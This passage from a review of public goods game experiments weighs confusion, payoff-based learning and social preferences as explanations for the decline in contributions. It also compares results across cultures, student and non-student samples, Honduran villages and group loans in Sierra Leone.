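In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to remove confusion before play began by requiring participants to answer ten control questions correctly, with feedback. Participants then contributed significantly more when they played with people than with computers, and the mix of player types also differed. Wang and colleagues concluded that social preferences play a crucial part in contributions, and that people who gave to computers were mainly following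 social norms.

Their own measure suggested that only 2.5 percent of participants in one experiment and 4 percent in the other misunderstood the game. But Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, pointed out that 74 percent of those in the second experiment failed the question that Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West had used. The two questions were:

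| Who used it | What it asks | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | If the others have put in 30 tokens in total, how much should you contribute to earn the most? | Nothing |
| Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West | Does the contribution that earns you the most in a round depend on what the others contribute? | No |

Someone who fully understands the game should get both right. Strømland and colleagues suggested that people who fail only the second may believe their choice can influence the others within the same round, as it could if players moved in turn. This misunderstanding is narrower than not knowing that each token contributed loses the player money.

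Both sides also cite a 2017 study by Toke Fosgaard, Lars Gårn Hansen and Erik Wengström, which had 2,042 participants. About 40 percent gave a wrong answer to a question like the one Wang and colleagues used, even after passing a quiz. Strømland and colleagues read the study as showing that confusion substantially changes the mix of types, whereas Gächter and Marino Fages cite it as evidence that the types mostly do not depend on understanding.

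Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), who also worked on that study, further objected in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior* that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with ordinary instructions, so they could not show that the training had reduced confusion. Participants also still gave substantial amounts to the computers. Wang and colleagues replied that experimenters should minimise confusion instead of using it to explain cooperation.

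Asking people whether they understood is even less informative, because those who are confidently wrong would say they did. In a large online experiment, only 2.8 percent of participants reported that they had not fully understood the task (Struwe, Blanco and Walker, 2024, *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*).

The idea that people carry a habit of cooperation over to computers is hard to rule out. Burton-Chellew and West accept that some people may feel moved to help even a computer. However, Fosgaard and Wengström report that in Ferraro and Vossler's experiments, people gave less to computers when the instructions called contributions donations rather than investments. This counts against the idea, because people with a habit of helping should give at least as much when contributions are called donations. The word "investment", which Andreoni's instructions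 also used, may instead lead some people to expect a profit.

#### Telling students the answer

A more direct test is to tell students how contributions affect earnings. In *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023) gave 93 Munich undergraduates either standard instructions or the same instructions with an extra paragraph. The extra paragraph explained that students would earn the most by contributing nothing, whatever the others did, that the group would earn the most if everyone contributed everything, and that anyone who contributed more than the others would earn less than they did.

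Students who read the paragraph filled in their tables much like those who did not, and 67 percent of them were conditional cooperators, compared with 60 percent of the others. Over ten rounds in fixed groups of three, those who read it contributed an average of 7.5 of their 20 points, while the others contributed 9.1, but this difference was not significant. The paragraph also had no significant effect on how contributions changed over the rounds after Granulo and colleagues accounted for students' expectations and tables.

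An experiment of this size could reliably detect only a difference of about 3.4 points or more, so the paragraph may well have reduced contributions somewhat. But students who had just read that giving loses money still gave 37 percent of what they had. Ignorance of the selfish strategy cannot explain most of their giving unless many of them ignored or disbelieved the paragraph. Some may have missed the point, since those who read the paragraph did no better on the control questions than the other students.

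### How earnings can teach or mislead

Confusion alone would leave contributions where they started. For contributions to fall, students must learn, and the simplest way is trial and error. A student changes their contribution, keeps moving it in the same direction if earnings rise, and reverses direction if earnings fall. In *Payoff-based learning explains the decline in cooperation in public goods games*, Burton-Chellew, Nax and West (2015) compared several rules of behaviour and found that one aimed at raising a player's own income explained individual choices best. According to a PsyPost article, a rule that judged success by how much the other players earned was not significant in any of their three versions of the game.

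Trial and error is unreliable in this game because a student's earnings depend heavily on what the others give. Suppose a student in the Zurich game gives 10 tokens, the other three give 30 in total, and the student earns 26. In the next round the student gives only 5, which alone would raise earnings by 3 tokens. But if the others' total falls to 20, the student gets 4 fewer tokens from the fund as a result and earns 25. Giving less was the right choice, yet earnings went down, and a student who learns only from earnings would go back to giving more.

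The same problem arises when a whole group's contributions fall together. Everyone earns less, so students who are learning the selfish strategy can see their incomes shrink as they adopt it. They can learn from their own earnings only when their contributions change differently from those of the rest of the group.

#### The influence index

Burton-Chellew and West measured how difficult this learning is by calculating how much of the range of a player's possible earnings depends on the player's own choice. With an endowment of 1, going from giving nothing to giving everything costs the player 1 − m, where m is the MPCR. If the other N − 1 members go from giving nothing to giving everything, the player gains m(N − 1). The influence index is the player's own part of the total:

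influence = (1 − m) / ((1 − m) + m(N − 1))

In the Zurich game, a student's own choice can change their earnings by up to 12 tokens, and the other three players can change them by up to 0.4 × 60, or 24 tokens. Influence is therefore 12/36, or 33 percent. With twelve players and the same MPCR, the student's own choice can still change their earnings by up to 12 tokens, but the other eleven players can change them by up to 88, so influence falls to 12 percent.

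A higher MPCR also reduces influence, because each mistake loses less money and other people's choices have more effect on a player's payoff. In Isaac, Walker and Thomas's groups of four, influence was 44 percent at an MPCR of 0.3 but only 10 percent at 0.75. The learning account therefore predicts a slower decline at the higher MPCR, which is what they found.

The index compares extreme cases, whereas learning depends on how closely contributions and earnings move together in practice. If the others choose at random and independently, and their contributions vary as much as the player's own, the correlation is:

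r = −(1 − m) / √((1 − m)² + (N − 1)m²)

Burton-Chellew and West estimated the correlations between a player's contributions and earnings by simulating a player who tried 11 different contributions while the rest of the group chose at random. In the Zurich game, the correlation is about −0.65. A correlation of −1 would mean that giving less always raised earnings, and a correlation of 0 would mean that players could not learn from their earnings how much to give.

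### Public goods inside a black box

To see whether people can learn this way, Burton-Chellew and West had 216 participants at Oxford, mostly students, play a public goods game without knowing it. In each of 16 rounds, participants decided how many of their 20 virtual coins to put into a "black box". They read that a formula would convert those coins into the coins they got back, and that the result was partly due to chance. The seemingly random part actually came from the contributions of the other people in their group.

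Participants did not know that anyone else was involved, so they could not be kind or fair to others, or disappointed in them. When asked afterwards what the experiment was about, at most five mentioned anything social, and more than half thought it was about risk, gambling or investing.

Each participant played three boxes with different group sizes or MPCRs, but the researchers analysed only the first box each person played. With three players and an MPCR of 0.4, contributions fell from 46 to 15 percent. In the other two boxes, where influence was much lower, contributions were still just over half in the last round.

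In a follow-up, Burton-Chellew and West (2022), in *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games*, replaced the hidden people with computers that chose at random. They also had some participants play the two difficult boxes for 40 rounds instead of 16. The last three columns of the table show the average contribution in the final round, out of 20 coins:

| Players | MPCR | Influence | Correlation, from the formula | Hidden people, 16 rounds | Hidden computers, 16 rounds | Hidden computers, 40 rounds |
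|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 | 43% | −0.73 | 3.0 | 4.7 | – |
| 12 | 0.4 | 12% | −0.41 | 10.3 | 9.7 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 11% | −0.17 | 10.1 | 9.4 | 6.2 |

Participants learned about equally well with people and with computers. In the difficult boxes they needed more than 16 rounds to learn, but after 40 rounds they gave far less and named a lower number when the researchers asked what the best contribution was.

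The black box shows that trial and error can produce a decline of roughly the usual size, but it does not show that this happens when people know they are in a group. In an earlier black-box experiment, Burton-Chellew and West found that contributions started at 40 to 50 percent and fell to about 15 percent by round 16, much as they did in the ordinary game. But Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber (2012), in *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game*, made a similar comparison and concluded that simple learning could not generate the ordinary pattern.

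Contributions in the black box and the ordinary game could follow identical curves for different reasons. Everyone in the black box starts without knowing how payoffs are determined. Students who read the ordinary instructions at least know that the fund pays everyone equally, and they can calculate the cost of contributing a token instead of discovering it from their payoffs.

### Learning across 237 games

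Burton-Chellew and West used the index to explain why contributions fall faster in some of the 237 published games than in others. They controlled for the number of rounds, whether players knew which was the last, how the groups were formed and what players saw after each round. Contributions fell faster in games where players had more influence over their own earnings. The index explained the differences better than group size and MPCR did as separate variables, and the simulated correlations explained them better than the index.

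Their estimate implies that contributions fall faster, by about 1.4 percentage points a round, in a game with a correlation of −0.73 than in one with −0.17, a large difference given that the average fall is 2.4 points. Individual experiments can differ from this pattern. In Andreoni's fixed groups of five, influence was only 20 percent, yet contributions fell by 4.1 points a round, faster than in Isaac, Walker and Thomas's low-return groups, where influence was at least 21 percent.

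In 27 of the games, players could also see what the other members of their group had given and earned. In these games, influence made no significant difference, and contributions generally fell faster or sooner. Within a round, whoever gives less earns more, so players in groups of any size can learn by comparing themselves with others. A player who already understood the payoffs could have worked out the others' earnings from their contributions. Still, people who dislike earning less than others may react more strongly when the difference is shown on the screen.

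Burton-Chellew and West also tested whether social motives could explain the differences in how fast contributions declined. Some of their models assumed that people dislike unequal contributions or earnings, and others that people are more patient with free riders when contributions do more good. They even searched 14 combinations of group size, MPCR and round for the best fit, whether or not any theory supported it. None of these models fit the data as well as the learning models. In the best of the 14, the decline was slower in larger groups and at higher MPCRs, as learning also predicts.

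#### Does the return change how willing people are to match?

This comparison assumes that the shares of conditional cooperators and free riders are the same at every group size and MPCR. Burton-Chellew and West made this assumption because they thought the idea of stable types would otherwise be almost meaningless. If it holds, people who dislike unequal earnings should reduce their contributions equally fast at any MPCR.

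Under inequity aversion, the shares of free riders and matchers should change with the MPCR. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a person matches the others' contributions only if their dislike of being ahead, β, is above 1 minus the MPCR. Raising the MPCR from 0.4 to 0.8 lowers that threshold from 0.6 to 0.2, so everyone with a β between those values should change from free riding to matching. With fewer free riders, contributions should fall more slowly, so inequity aversion could produce the same pattern as learning. The researchers tested a model in which a higher MPCR slows the decline, as a form of patience, and it fitted worse than the index. But that model was not designed to represent a changing mix of types.

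Gächter and Marino Fages provide the missing evidence, because they gave the strategy-method table to people at both MPCRs. They used both the original task and their alternative version, in which each table counts half of the time. These are the averages in groups of three, out of 10 tokens:

| | First study, MPCR 0.4 | First study, MPCR 0.8 | Second study, MPCR 0.4 | Second study, MPCR 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
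| Table entries, original version | 3.9 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| Table entries, alternative version | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| What people expected others to give | 4.0 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| What people gave | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.8 | 4.7 |

The mix of types was very similar at both returns. The only significant change in the tables was a rise of about half a token, which appeared only in the original version. Burton-Chellew and West's assumption therefore looks reasonable for these two MPCRs. This result alone does not refute Fehr and Schmidt's model, because about 80 percent of people were conditional cooperators overall, so there were few free riders who could have switched at the higher return. The results at an MPCR of 0.04, where most people still matched, are harder to reconcile with the model.

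The amount people expected others to contribute did change. If a higher MPCR raises these expectations but does not change the tables, groups should start higher and fall towards the same level as before, so contributions would drop faster. If the tables also rise by half a token, contributions should settle about one token higher, assuming the tables have the same slope as in Zurich. Groups would also start about one token higher, so the decline would be about as steep. Neither case produces the slower decline that repeated games show at higher returns.

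Conditional cooperation could explain why contributions decline more slowly at higher MPCRs if people match their contributions more closely to what they expect from others when the MPCR is higher. The first study found some sign of this, as each token people expected from others had a larger effect on their own contribution at the higher MPCR, but the second study did not confirm it. All participants made one-off decisions online, so the studies did not measure how their contributions would change over ten rounds. For now, learning explains the effect of the MPCR on the speed of decline better than the measured tables and expectations do.

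### Separating earnings from other people's contributions

In most repeated games, students see both their own earnings and what the group gave, so either could cause the decline. Burton-Chellew and Guérin separated the two in an experiment with 616 participants in Lausanne, most of them students. They used the Zurich payoffs and instructions, with fixed groups of four playing nine rounds, and varied only what people saw after each round:

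| Shown after each round | Groups | Average fall per round (points) | Groups with a significant downward trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 | 1.0 | 24% |
| The others' contributions | 53 | 1.9 | 36% |
| Own earnings | 40 | 3.6 | 70% |
| Both | 40 | 3.4 | 65% |

Contributions dropped from 49 to 18 percent among people who saw only their earnings, and from 47 to 29 percent among those who saw only what others gave. The main result was similar in both years of the experiment, although people in the conditions with social information saw each member's contribution in one year and only the group's average in the next.

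The comparison between earnings alone and contributions alone is not clear-cut, because people can work out from their earnings how much the others gave. A student who gives 10 tokens and earns 26, for example, can tell that the other three gave 30 in total. People who saw only their earnings could therefore have been reacting to one another.

A better comparison is between people who saw only contributions and people who saw both contributions and earnings. The second group could have calculated their earnings from the contributions, yet their contributions fell 1.5 points a round faster than the first group's (95 percent confidence interval about 0.4 to 2.5). This is strong evidence that people respond directly to their earnings. It does not quite prove that they were learning something new, since seeing earnings every round may also make people who understand the game think more about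 money.

#### How much the others' contributions mattered

Burton-Chellew and Guérin concluded that social information had a small or negligible effect, because contributions did not fall significantly faster when people saw what others gave than when they saw nothing. They estimated that contributions fell 0.9 points a round faster with social information, but with only 21 groups in the condition without feedback, the confidence interval runs from 0.5 points slower to 2.2 points faster. The true effect could be zero or as large as the effect of adding earnings.

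Contributions also seem to have fallen somewhat among people who received no feedback, and who therefore could not have been disappointed in others or learned from their earnings. Burton-Chellew and Guérin suggested that these people used the time to think and to reread the instructions, which were always available on screen. In the smaller experiment by Neugebauer and colleagues, contributions did not decline significantly without feedback, so it is unclear how general the decline is.

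#### Playing with computers before and after

Before and after the nine rounds, each participant also made one decision in a group with three computers that chose at random. The researchers told participants that nobody else would gain or lose from these decisions. In the first one, 82 percent of participants contributed something, and the average contribution was 41 percent, only slightly less than in the first round with other people.

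In the second decision, the average contribution was between 27 and 35 percent, depending on the condition. It fell most among people who had seen their earnings. Disappointment with other people should not have changed how much anyone gave to a computer that chose at random, so this pattern supports learning. But even people without feedback reduced their contributions to computers by 9 percentage points. Someone who gave the average amount in the first decision lost only about 12 centimes, so a few people may not have thought the question worth much effort.

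Afterwards, the researchers asked whether someone who wants to earn the most in a single round should base their contribution on what the others give. Only 25 percent correctly answered no, while 53 percent answered yes, 19 percent answered sometimes and 3 percent did not know. The researchers noticed that these shares resemble the usual shares of free riders and conditional cooperators.

People who answered correctly were less likely to give to the computers, but many still did:

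| Answer to the question | Gave to computers before | Gave to computers after |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (153 people) | 69% | 49% |
| Anything else (463 people) | 86% | 77% |

Half of those who knew that the best choice does not depend on others still gave money to computers at the end. They may have known that one contribution is always best without realising that it is zero. Or they may have been following a habit, or not have cared about a few centimes. Giving to computers suggests that people contribute for reasons other than concern for the group, but it does not show exactly what they have misunderstood.

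Finally, 568 participants chose the description that best fitted their motives when playing with people. Of these, 54 percent wanted to make as much money as possible for themselves, 6 percent wanted to make more than others, 28 percent wanted to avoid unequal outcomes, and 12 percent wanted the group to earn as much as possible, even at their own expense. Burton-Chellew and Guérin stressed the selfish majority, which is striking because few people like to admit to selfishness. Yet 40 percent claimed a social motive, and all participants answered after nine rounds in which most groups had become less generous.

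### Sudden changes of course

Gradual learning does not fit the way students give more again at a surprise restart. Hausladen and colleagues see a similar problem with their Switchers, who alternate between giving a lot and giving little. They argue that trial-and-error learning models describe continuous adjustment, even when people learn fast, and so cannot account for abrupt reversals.

Players who try to learn from their earnings and fail might still look like Switchers. Most of the Switchers came from internet games with groups of 10, 40 or 100 people, where a player's own choice has little influence on their earnings. In a group of 40 with an MPCR of 0.3, that influence is less than 6 percent. A player who tries a low contribution there is almost as likely to see their earnings fall as rise, and may respond to a fall by trying a high contribution.

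## Whether the findings hold beyond Western students

Contributions might start near half, decline and vary widely because of the rules of the game, which reward keeping tokens wherever people play it. The pattern might also depend on the students who usually play it. In 2010 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and the psychologists Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan warned against generalising about humanity from people who are Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD). Gächter, Herrmann and Thöni (2010) note in *Culture and Cooperation* that Henrich and his colleagues showed that Western subjects often lie at the edge of the range of human behaviour.

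Applied to public goods games, the argument implies that people elsewhere should behave noticeably differently from Western students, who should often be near one end of the range. It does not imply that Western students should give more or less than others. What to expect also depends on why contributions decline. If people give less because they learn from their earnings, contributions should fall in every country, since payoffs are the same everywhere. If people follow local habits and expectations, both the starting level and the decline could vary between countries.

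The 237 games that Burton-Chellew and West collected cannot show whether the findings hold beyond Western students, because the dataset does not record where each game was played. The best evidence comes from researchers who ran the same game in several places.

### Students in 16 cities

In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the same experiment in 16 cities, with 1,120 undergraduates in total. Students played ten rounds in fixed groups of four, with 20 tokens each and an MPCR of 0.4, and saw what the other members had given after each round. They then played ten more rounds in which they could pay one token to deduct three from another member. The students were of similar age, came from middle-class or upper-middle-class families and mostly did not know one another.

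The table gives the average contribution over all ten rounds, out of 20 tokens, with the cities sorted into the cultural areas that the same three researchers used in 2010:

| Cultural area | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| English-speaking | Boston 9.3, Nottingham 6.9, Melbourne 4.9 | Boston 18.0, Nottingham 15.0, Melbourne 14.1 |
| Protestant Europe | Copenhagen 11.5, St. Gallen 10.1, Zurich 9.3, Bonn 9.2 | Copenhagen 17.7, St. Gallen 16.7, Zurich 16.2, Bonn 14.5 |
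| Orthodox and ex-communist | Dnipropetrovsk 10.6, Minsk 10.5, Samara 9.7 | Dnipropetrovsk 10.9, Minsk 12.9, Samara 11.7 |
| Southern Europe | Athens 6.4, Istanbul 5.4 | Athens 5.7, Istanbul 7.1 |
| Arabic-speaking | Muscat 10.0, Riyadh 7.6 | Muscat 9.9, Riyadh 6.9 |
| Confucian | Chengdu 8.0, Seoul 7.9 | Chengdu 13.9, Seoul 14.7 |

Without punishment, average contributions ranged from 25 percent of the endowment in Melbourne to 58 percent in Copenhagen, both in rich Western countries. The seven cities in the first two rows averaged 8.7 tokens and the other nine averaged 8.5, so Western students as a group contributed about as much as the others.

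The Western cities did stand out when students could punish each other, with all seven among the eight cities with the highest contributions, along with Seoul. In some of the other cities, students often punished people who had given as much as they had or more, and contributions were lowest where this was most common. Punishment had always raised contributions in earlier American and Western European experiments of this kind, but it made no significant difference in five of the 16 cities. The warning about Western subjects therefore applies much more to the game with punishment than to the ordinary game.

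The ten-round averages combine the starting level with the decline, so two cities with the same average could have started at different levels and declined at different rates. Gächter and colleagues found that contributions fell over the rounds in 13 of the 16 cities. Contributions looked more stable in Athens, Riyadh and Muscat. Students in Muscat, who averaged 10 tokens, therefore seem to have given about half their tokens throughout, and those in Athens about a third.

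Whether contributions fell also depended significantly on the cultural area. To test this, Gächter and colleagues calculated how consistently each group's average contribution rose or fell with the round number. This measures how regular the decline was, not how steep, so a group whose average falls by a tenth of a token every round gets the same score as one whose average falls by a whole token. The three exceptions are also based on only 36 groups in total, 11 of them in Athens.

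#### How much of the variation is cultural

Gächter and colleagues then calculated how much of the variation in contributions each source explained. Without punishment, the six cultural areas accounted for 3.9 percent, differences between groups within an area for 29.3 percent and differences between members of the same group for 16.0 percent. The round number accounted for another 7.4 percent, and the rest was unexplained.

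For comparison, the researchers simulated players who chose at random, and culture explained only 0.04 percent of the variation in contributions. That benchmark is too low, because members of a real group influence one another and a few generous groups can make a whole area look generous. If the 280 real groups had been assigned to the six areas at random, culture would have explained about 0.6 percent. The actual figure is more than six times as high, so there is a cultural difference, but a student's group explains far more of the variation than their part of the world does.

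Gächter and colleagues also described contributions within each area as remarkably similar, because differences between cities in the same area were at most weakly significant. But Boston's average contribution was almost twice Melbourne's, and the difference was two-thirds as large as that between the highest and lowest of all 16 cities. With 14 groups in Boston and ten in Melbourne, the study could detect only a large difference between them.

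### Conditional cooperation on three continents

Students in different countries could give similar amounts for different reasons. In *Conditional cooperation on three continents*, Kocher, Cherry and colleagues (2007) looked for such differences by using the strategy method with 36 students at each of three universities: Appalachian State University in North Carolina, the University of Innsbruck in Austria and a university in Tokyo. The students played one round in groups of three, with 20 tokens each and an MPCR of 0.6. The researchers followed a written script for every step and had the instructions translated into German and Japanese, then back into English as a check.

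The average unconditional contribution was between 7.2 and 8.1 tokens (36 to 41 percent of the endowment) in all three countries, and the differences were not significant. This is the most direct comparison of starting levels because nobody had seen anyone else's choice. It shows no sign that American or Austrian students start unusually high or low.

The mix of types differed much more:

| Type | United States | Austria | Japan |
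|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | 81% | 44% | 42% |
| Free riders | 8% | 22% | 36% |
| Triangle contributors | 0% | 11% | 11% |
| Others | 11% | 22% | 11% |

American students also matched other group members' contributions more closely. The two Western countries, the United States and Austria, therefore differed more than Austria and Japan did, which does not fit a simple division between Western students and everyone else.

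With only 36 students per country, the true share of conditional cooperators could plausibly be about 30 to 60 percent in Austria and about 65 to 90 percent in the United States. These ranges do not overlap, but each country's students came from one university. Kocher and colleagues also counted people as conditional cooperators only if their entries never fell as other group members gave more. Some of the Austrians in the "others" row might have qualified under the looser rules used in other studies.

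The averages were surprisingly similar across countries, given that the mix of types differed. This is partly because students who entered only zeros in the table gave nothing in their unconditional choice in the United States but about 3 tokens in Austria and Japan. Conditional cooperators gave about 9 tokens in every country.

If imperfect matching drives the decline, contributions should fall more slowly among students who match others' contributions as closely as these Americans did. Kocher and colleagues could not test this because their experiment had only one round. In the 16-city experiment, students in Boston and Zurich both averaged 9.3 tokens over ten rounds, which shows no sign of higher contributions among Americans, although neither city's students took part in the three-country comparison.

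### Students and other adults

Comparing students with students removes many differences in age and education, but it doesn't show whether students resemble other people in their own country. Michèle Belot, Raymond Duch and Luis Miller compared students with other people, and Gächter, Herrmann and Thöni did so separately. *Conducting interactive experiments online* cites both comparisons as evidence that students are less cooperative than other adults.

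The same study compared workers recruited on Mechanical Turk with people who played in a laboratory. These are the average contributions without punishment:

| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 11.0 | 15.0 |
| Round 10 | 4.6 | 7.9 |
| Average over ten rounds | 8.3 | 12.5 |

Online participants began by contributing 36 percent more than laboratory participants, before they could have reacted to anyone. Contributions then fell by similar amounts, about 7 units online and 6 in the laboratory. The people or the setting therefore affected how much participants gave, but had little effect on how fast contributions declined.

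Online participants were older on average, and older people gave more in the first round, but this explained only part of the difference. The rest could come from playing at home instead of in a laboratory. The averages exclude groups in which somebody dropped out. If people were more likely to leave groups with low contributions, online participants would look more cooperative in later rounds than they really were, though this could hardly explain the gap in round one.

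In *How much can we learn about voluntary climate action*, Goeschl, Kettner and colleagues (2020) compared German students with people recruited from the general population. Each participant made one decision in an abstract public goods game and another about paying for real reductions in carbon dioxide emissions. Non-students gave more on average in both tasks. Goeschl and colleagues concluded that policymakers who rely on student experiments are likely to overestimate how selfish the public is.

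Their experiment also shows that contributions in the game may reveal little about cooperation outside it. With standard group sizes and returns, students and non-students who gave more in the game did not give significantly more towards cutting emissions. The link became stronger, mainly among students, when the game resembled the climate problem more closely, with larger groups, a lower return to each person and unequal benefits.

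There is less evidence on whether contributions vary more among non-students than among students. The non-students in Goeschl and colleagues' study were a more varied group, but their contributions were not necessarily more spread out. In the internet games with the general public that Hausladen and colleagues pooled, more people began with an intermediate amount than in the other games, but the groups were also much larger.

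#### Economics students

Economics students might be unusual even among students. They may learn in class that free riding is the rational choice, or people who already think that way may choose economics. Marwell and Ames found that graduate students in economics gave less than anyone else, but their study can't show which explanation is right because it compared people who had already chosen economics with people who had not.

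Neither possibility can explain the usual pattern, however. Contributions started higher among Andreoni's economics students than among Fischbacher and Gächter's non-economists, and fell in both experiments. The higher start may be due to Andreoni's higher MPCR, but it is the opposite of what one would expect if studying economics strongly discouraged giving. An introductory course also covers much less economics than a graduate degree, so these experiments do not contradict Marwell and Ames.

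### Small-scale societies

Henrich and a team of anthropologists and economists ran experiments in 15 small-scale societies, including hunter-gatherer communities. Behaviour varied widely between the societies. According to Gächter and colleagues, much of that variation was related to how much people depended on cooperation for their livelihood, how much of their food they bought in markets, how large their communities were and whether they belonged to a world religion.

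This is strong evidence that a person's society affects how they treat others in an experiment, but most of it comes from bargaining games, not public goods games. The main one was the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither gets anything. People generally played only once. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about how much people initially put into a common fund, and none about whether they would give less over ten rounds.

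Local customs could affect the starting level. In one public goods experiment in Kenya, the instructions were neutral, but participants called the game "harambee", their word for community work. If players treat an unfamiliar game as a version of something they know, their first contributions may follow the rules of that activity. The same could be true of Western students who read about investing in a group exchange.

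### Ten rounds in Honduran villages

*Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths*, from December 2025, fills part of this gap with a standard linear game played by 2,591 people in 134 villages in western Honduras. The average participant was 37, and a quarter had no schooling. They played on tablets in anonymous groups of five from the same village, and each person received 12 lempiras per round, with an MPCR of 0.4. The stakes were far higher for the villagers than they usually are for students, because participants earned between 98 and 290 lempiras for the session in a region where a typical cash income is about 50 lempiras a day.

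Average contributions fell from just over 7 lempiras in the first round to about 6 in the tenth. People thus began by giving nearly 60 percent of their endowment and still gave about half at the end. The following comparison shows how much of the initial contribution remained after ten rounds:

| Participants | Last round as a share of the first |
|---|---|
| Laboratory participants in *Conducting interactive experiments online* | 42% |
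| Online participants in the same study | 52% |
| Average of 237 published games (implied) | 55% |
| Honduran villagers | about 85% |

The villagers' contributions fell by about 1 percentage point a round, less than half the average rate in the 237 games. Despite the higher stakes, they did not start lower. But the researchers did not tell them how many rounds there would be, and contributions had also held up among the American students whose games ended at random. The villagers also knew that the other players were neighbours, though not which ones. The slower decline may therefore have more to do with these conditions than with Honduras.

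#### High and low paths

While the average fell slightly, contributions became more spread out, and their variance rose by almost 25 percent. The number of people giving nothing grew from 165 to 224, but the number giving everything hardly changed, staying between 218 and 237. Most people also stayed on the side where they started:

| First round | Gave at least 6 lempiras in round 10 | Gave less than 6 in round 10 |
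|---|---|---|
| At least 6 lempiras (1,527 people) | 1,055 (69%) | 472 (31%) |
| Less than 6 lempiras (1,064 people) | 195 (18%) | 869 (82%) |

The researchers describe this as a split into lasting high and low paths. A statistical model that assumed two underlying states estimated contributions of about 4 lempiras in the low state and about 9 in the high one. People rarely switched between states, but they moved from high to low more often than the reverse, which is why the average fell.

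The researchers also found a critical mass for whole villages. A village had an even chance of finishing high if about 60 percent of its players had started above 5.75 lempiras, and much better odds if more had. The researchers took this as a sign that early cooperation encourages more cooperation. But the individual figures in the table would produce nearly the same threshold even if players had no influence on each other. If 69 percent of high starters stay high and 18 percent of low starters move up, a village needs about 62 percent high starters for half of its players to finish high.

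The figure of 5.75 lempiras comes from an estimate of how people's contributions changed from one round to the next. On average, people below that level raised their contributions and people above it lowered them. A tipping point that drove people apart would have the opposite effect. The pattern could arise without any tipping point if each person's contributions fluctuated around their own lasting level, some around 4 lempiras and others around 9.

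The evidence on whether groups influenced how their members' contributions changed is mixed. In one of the researchers' models, people showed almost no response to what the rest of the group had given in the previous round. In another, which used the others' contributions from two rounds earlier to isolate their influence, people gave about one lempira more for each extra lempira the others had given on average. Most of the remaining variation was between individuals, and little was between villages. The experiment therefore provides good evidence of lasting differences between people, and weaker evidence that groups with similar beginnings diverge towards high or low cooperation.

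Schooling does not easily explain why students in richer countries give less than other adults, because more educated villagers gave slightly more. The estimated difference between no schooling and the highest level was only about 0.7 lempiras. Men gave about 0.6 lempiras more than women, and each additional friend in the village was associated with giving 0.03 lempiras more. Household wealth made no reliable difference.

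### Group loans in Sierra Leone

The Honduran sessions were experiments that ended the same day, whereas *Punctuated decline of human cooperation*, published in April 2026, followed 7,108 borrowers in Sierra Leone for up to five years. They belonged to 1,589 groups of two to six people who had chosen one another and were jointly responsible for a loan. Each member borrowed between roughly $50 and $520, and monthly repayments took about a quarter of a typical borrower's expected profit. If a group failed to repay in full, all its members lost access to further loans.

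Repaying a group loan is a threshold game rather than a linear one, because members gain nothing if the group falls just short of full repayment. A borrower whose payment decides whether the group gets another loan has a selfish reason to pay. But each member would still prefer that the others cover part of what he or she owes. In 91 percent of the 35 groups where researchers conducted interviews, at least one member had reportedly paid less than they owed at some point.

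The researchers measured cooperation by the share of each month's instalment that a group paid within 30 days. After they adjusted for loan size, season and other differences, this share fell by about 2.2 percentage points a month within a loan and averaged 4.7 points lower with each new loan. Among groups that took another loan, the share rose by an average of 4.2 points between the end of one loan and the first payment on the next. The estimates imply that the monthly decline then became faster with later loans, from 1.7 points during the first to 2.9 during the fifth.

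The lender excluded groups that repaid badly, and only 197 groups received five loans. Payments declined and recovered among those 197 too, so the loss of the other groups does not explain this pattern.

The jump at a new loan resembles the restart effect in the laboratory, but more had changed than the round count. Staff reminded borrowers of their shared responsibility, groups had just received more money, and 18 percent of groups had become smaller, often because they had removed a member who did not pay. To check whether available cash fully explained the jump, the researchers also measured how promptly groups paid anything at all, since even a poor group could make a small payment on time. This measure rose by 2.9 points at a new loan.

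The researchers concluded that people's motivation and effort faded, and borrowers described fellow members as "lethargic" or "tired of paying". The researchers argued that learning could not explain the decline, because groups that had already completed several loans knew the rules but still paid less as each new loan went on. Strategic planning did not explain it well either, since someone who pays for months and then lets the group default has wasted the earlier payments.

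These arguments are convincing for the loans, but they do not rule out learning or strategy in the student experiments. A student can learn that every contributed token loses money, but a repayment that keeps the group's credit open is not simply a loss. Groups in Sierra Leone also often paid more in the final months of a loan, when they could still gain another loan, whereas a student in the last round of a standard game has nothing to gain by giving.
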